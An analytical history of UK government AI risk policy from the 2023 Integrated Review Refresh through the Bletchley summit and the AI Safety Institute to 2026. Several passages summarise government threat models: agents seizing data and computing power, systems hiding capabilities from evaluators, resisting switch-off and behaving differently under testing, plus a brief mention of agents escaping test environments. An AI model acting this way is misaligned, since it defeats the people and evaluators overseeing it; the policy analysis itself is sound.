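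Ministers had meanwhile begun to prepare for an AI emergency in its own right. They committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. They wrote in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, that a major incident of this kind could move "quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. They also proposed to look at how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses, which would give officials some of the data they lack for estimating how likely such incidents are.

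The case for adding an acute scenario about AI agents to the register is much stronger than it was in 2023. Under the government's rule, a scenario qualifies for separate treatment if it needs significantly different planning, and ministers have now said that a major incident involving AI agents would need such planning. The scenario's first likelihood score might have to span several bands, but the score for digital failure already does. The gradual effects of AI on jobs, trust and competitiveness can stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose method suits them.

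## How policy moved from the Refresh to the Bletchley summit

When ministers published the Refresh in March 2023, they had not announced an AI summit. By 2 November, they had hosted one at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into an institute that tests AI models for danger. Whether this was a new policy or a continuation of the old one depends largely on what happened between April and June.

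### March to June

On 29 March, sixteen days after the Refresh, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary approach was working.

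The white paper covered more kinds of harm than the Refresh had. Donelan wrote that AI could cause physical harm, affect mental health and undermine national security, and the government added threats to privacy and human rights. It also promised central functions, including one to assess and monitor AI risks across the economy, which gave officials a continuing task that the Refresh had not. But ministers repeatedly justified this work by the need for public trust, arguing that without it people would not use AI and the country would lose the benefits.

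On 24 April, the UK Government gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million. It modelled the Taskforce on the one that had secured COVID-19 vaccines, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots were due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, and Donelan said that "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of these systems. She again cited trust, reasoning that people and businesses would adopt AI more readily if it worked dependably.

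The public argument about AI was changing. The day after the Refresh, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Later in March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ministers had not described AI in those terms in the Refresh, ten weeks earlier. The statement does not record whether Sunak thought an existential threat was likely.

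Six days later the same three company heads, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence warning that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the other signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

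The government took up the warning almost at once, citing it in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 June while Sunak was in Washington, as background to a summit that autumn on the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them together. The same announcement promoted Britain as a place to do business, welcoming a new European headquarters for AI development from the American data company Palantir and presenting Brexit as a reason the country could act faster than others. Sunak's aim of leading on safety was evidently compatible with the Refresh's aim of leading on the technology.

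On 18 June he appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. In April, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for this research. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated", a view that does not appear in the Refresh.

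### A new name and a risk function

On 7 September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, explained the change in a statement on 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). He said the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". The Taskforce's advisers now included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems aligned with what people intend, as well as the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

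Camrose also confirmed that his department had set up the central risk function promised in March. The function would identify, measure and monitor AI risks with help from industry, academia and the Taskforce. The Taskforce still had to pursue its earlier aims of strengthening British AI capability and developing uses for advanced models in the public sector.

By then the government had set five objectives for the summit. The countries would seek a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a process for working together on them. They would also discuss what individual organisations should do to improve safety, where researchers could collaborate, and how safe AI could do good around the world.

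### The October papers on frontier AI

The government published three papers on 25 October to inform the summit. In the main discussion paper, the UK Government (2023) concentrated on misuse, social harms and loss of control. The second paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. It is the closest of the three to the Refresh's passage on harm because much of it concerns better tools for attackers. But it also covers the erosion of public trust by synthetic media and the physical risks of building AI into infrastructure. The government also judged in this paper that regulation was probably failing to anticipate future developments.

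The third paper, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), looked furthest ahead. The Government Office for Science consulted more than fifty experts for it between April and September, and grouped what they were most unsure about into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how well safety measures would work, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Analysts then examined which combinations of answers could plausibly occur together, and held workshops to develop five of these combinations into scenarios for 2030.

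| Scenario for 2030 | State of the technology | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release agents that plan and act with little supervision | Severe cyber attacks, accidents, and terrorists trying to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies control narrow but capable systems, including robots | Unemployment and poverty, concentrated in certain sectors |
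| AI "Wild West" | Companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states offer many moderately capable systems | Fraud, voice cloning, espionage and political interference |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | One large company sells a system it calls artificial general intelligence | Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is hiding what it can do |
| AI disappoints | Models are only somewhat better than in 2023 | Errors, misuse and stagnant productivity |

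The office intended these futures to be unpleasant. It wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions, so it left out scenarios with mostly favourable outcomes and assumed no new government intervention. The scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. They are more useful for showing that different dangers call for different policies. Controls on a few large laboratories might help in the "knife edge" scenario but would do little about agents that anyone can download.

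In the first scenario, agents seize data and computing power to complete the tasks their users set. When the Government Office for Science wrote this, agents such as AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop. By the summer of 2026, more capable agents had escaped test environments. The office has since revised its scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six critical uncertainties instead of five, and the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

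In the 2023 paper, the office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, but reported that many experts thought one highly unlikely. A model would need control over something with great power to do harm, such as weapons or financial systems, and would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. The office described three ways this could happen. A system acting on its own could pursue its goal in a way that harmed people and resist being switched off. One company's model could come to underlie many vital systems and then fail. Or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer manage without systems they did not understand.

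Experts agreed more about the warning signs than about the likelihood. They were most worried by systems that could act independently, evade shutdown, cooperate with other AI systems, improve themselves, or behave differently when they detected a test. They disagreed about whether anyone could build a reliable way to shut such a system down. The office also warned that many of those predicting artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, a fair caution given how prominent company heads were in the debate.

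The Refresh's passage on harm is very narrow compared with this. The office sorted future risks into eight categories, and the passage, which covers spyware and ransomware, belongs to the first, new capabilities for malicious actors. It does not cover misuse without malice, poor performance, unexpected interactions between AI systems, wider effects on society, loss of control, overreliance, or the benefits people might lose because they feared AI. But Sunak presented the Refresh to Parliament as policy, whereas the office said its paper was not a statement of policy. The paper is therefore evidence that the government had asked much broader questions by October, but it does not show that the government had adopted the answers.

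### The summit and the institute

On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) described himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he also adopted the May statement's position that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that he told the public the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

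The summit opened on 1 November with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed. In a report on the meeting published by the UK Parliament, ministers described the declaration as an initial common understanding of frontier AI and its risks, with a commitment to build shared scientific evidence about them. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration created no binding rules, but it was valuable because governments as far apart as those of the United States and China endorsed the same description of the problem.

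On the first day of the Bletchley summit, one of the roundtables discussed misuse of the newest models and the next generation, including in biology and cyber attacks, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should have a role in testing models before and after release.

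Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute in his October speech and that the government published the institute's functions on 2 November. The institute made the Taskforce permanent. Its mission, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI.

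*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, but the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability stayed in the science department.

### Continuity or a change of direction

Several facts support the case for continuity. The Taskforce that ministers promised in the Refresh received its money in April, its chair in June and a new name in September, and became the institute in November. The summit also fits the Refresh's commitment to "engage creatively" where international institutions left gaps. Some of the work on risk began before the company heads signed the extinction statement. The white paper's central function dates from March, and the Government Office for Science began its research in April.

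The argument that policy changed rests on the Taskforce's purpose. In March it was to build national capability in foundation models, and in April it was to spend its money on infrastructure and procurement. By June its chair was preparing safety research, and by September it was named after the models it would evaluate. In November the government moved the Taskforce's original purposes, including the work on "sovereign capability" promised in the Refresh, to the science department rather than to the Taskforce's successor.

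The meaning of "safe" also changed. In April, a safe model was mainly a reliable one that a hospital or business could trust. In the September statement, safety meant protecting the public from what a powerful model might do or help someone else to do. Making models reliable directly helps adoption, while protecting the public can give a government reason to delay or restrict it.

When a committee chair suggested that the government had shifted "very much to safety first" after the white paper, Camrose replied, "I do acknowledge that", according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament. He conceded that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but insisted that its content had not. His distinction is reasonable for the white paper, which discussed harm and set up a function to monitor it, but less convincing for the Taskforce, whose tasks changed.

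The foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The release explains the government's new interest in AI better than its new direction, because the government already knew about ChatGPT when it wrote the Refresh and had responded with a plan to build capability. Events after the Refresh explain the new direction better. In its later *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) counted heightened concern about risks to society among the major developments since March.

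On balance, the institution continued but its main purpose changed, and the decisive change came in June. Ministers had shown some interest in safety before then, so the policy did not begin with the extinction statement. But the statement coincided with a new priority, and ministers cited it when they announced the summit.

### Present harms and the people affected

The narrower focus on frontier AI drew criticism. On 30 October, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They gave examples of harm already happening, such as algorithms dismissing employees or unfairly marking down loan applicants. Experts quoted by Computer Weekly also thought the government was too concerned with speculative catastrophes. The Royal Academy of Engineering was milder. In *Academy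 responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, it welcomed the summit and the institute but wanted ministers to manage short-term risks as well as long-term ones.

The government could answer that civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, took part and that its discussion paper covered social harms. Ministers had also limited the summit to risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, and said it would build on wider work at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere. A two-day meeting needs a limited subject, and few governments had yet discussed these systems together.

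That answers the charge of neglect better than the charge of exclusion. A simple scoring program can deprive someone of a job while being far less advanced than frontier AI, so the summit's scope deliberately left out many of the harms in the letter. A few invitations to research institutes also do not give the affected workers a say. The UK Government's own analysts took a middle position. In the October paper on future risks, they advised that reducing today's harms would be good preparation for some later ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for unpredictable future ones "would be inefficient".

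### The invitation to China

In June Sunak stressed the role of "likeminded allies" in building an international framework for AI, but by September his government had decided to invite China to the summit. Liz Truss, who as Prime Minister had requested the update that became the Refresh, wrote to Sunak in October asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak replied to such critics in his Royal Society speech, saying that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had similarly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field.

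Both sides could find support in the Refresh, which divided the UK Government's China policy into three strands: protect, align and engage. Under "engage", Britain would deal directly with China, including in international forums, and cooperate where possible on global challenges. The Refresh gave climate and health as examples, not AI, but the same reasoning applies to AI dangers that cross borders. Under "protect", the government promised to guard British technology and to "always put national security first" when aims conflicted. It would also "align" with allies, because Britain alone could do little to influence Beijing.

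The arrangements at Bletchley roughly followed these three strands. China's vice-minister for science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part on the first day, and China joined the declaration, but it was not among the governments that agreed the plans for testing models on the second day. British officials could discuss shared dangers with Chinese officials without showing them how British evaluators examined a model. The invitation was consistent with the Refresh as written, and Truss's objection would have been stronger if the summit had involved sharing sensitive technology.

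### The AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the Labour government changed the body's name to the AI Security Institute, as Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute* notes. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it further from the present harms that campaigners had raised in 2023, although it still covered crime. In 2026 the institute was still testing the most advanced models, and in April ministers relied on its results for Anthropic's Mythos when they warned businesses about cyber attacks.
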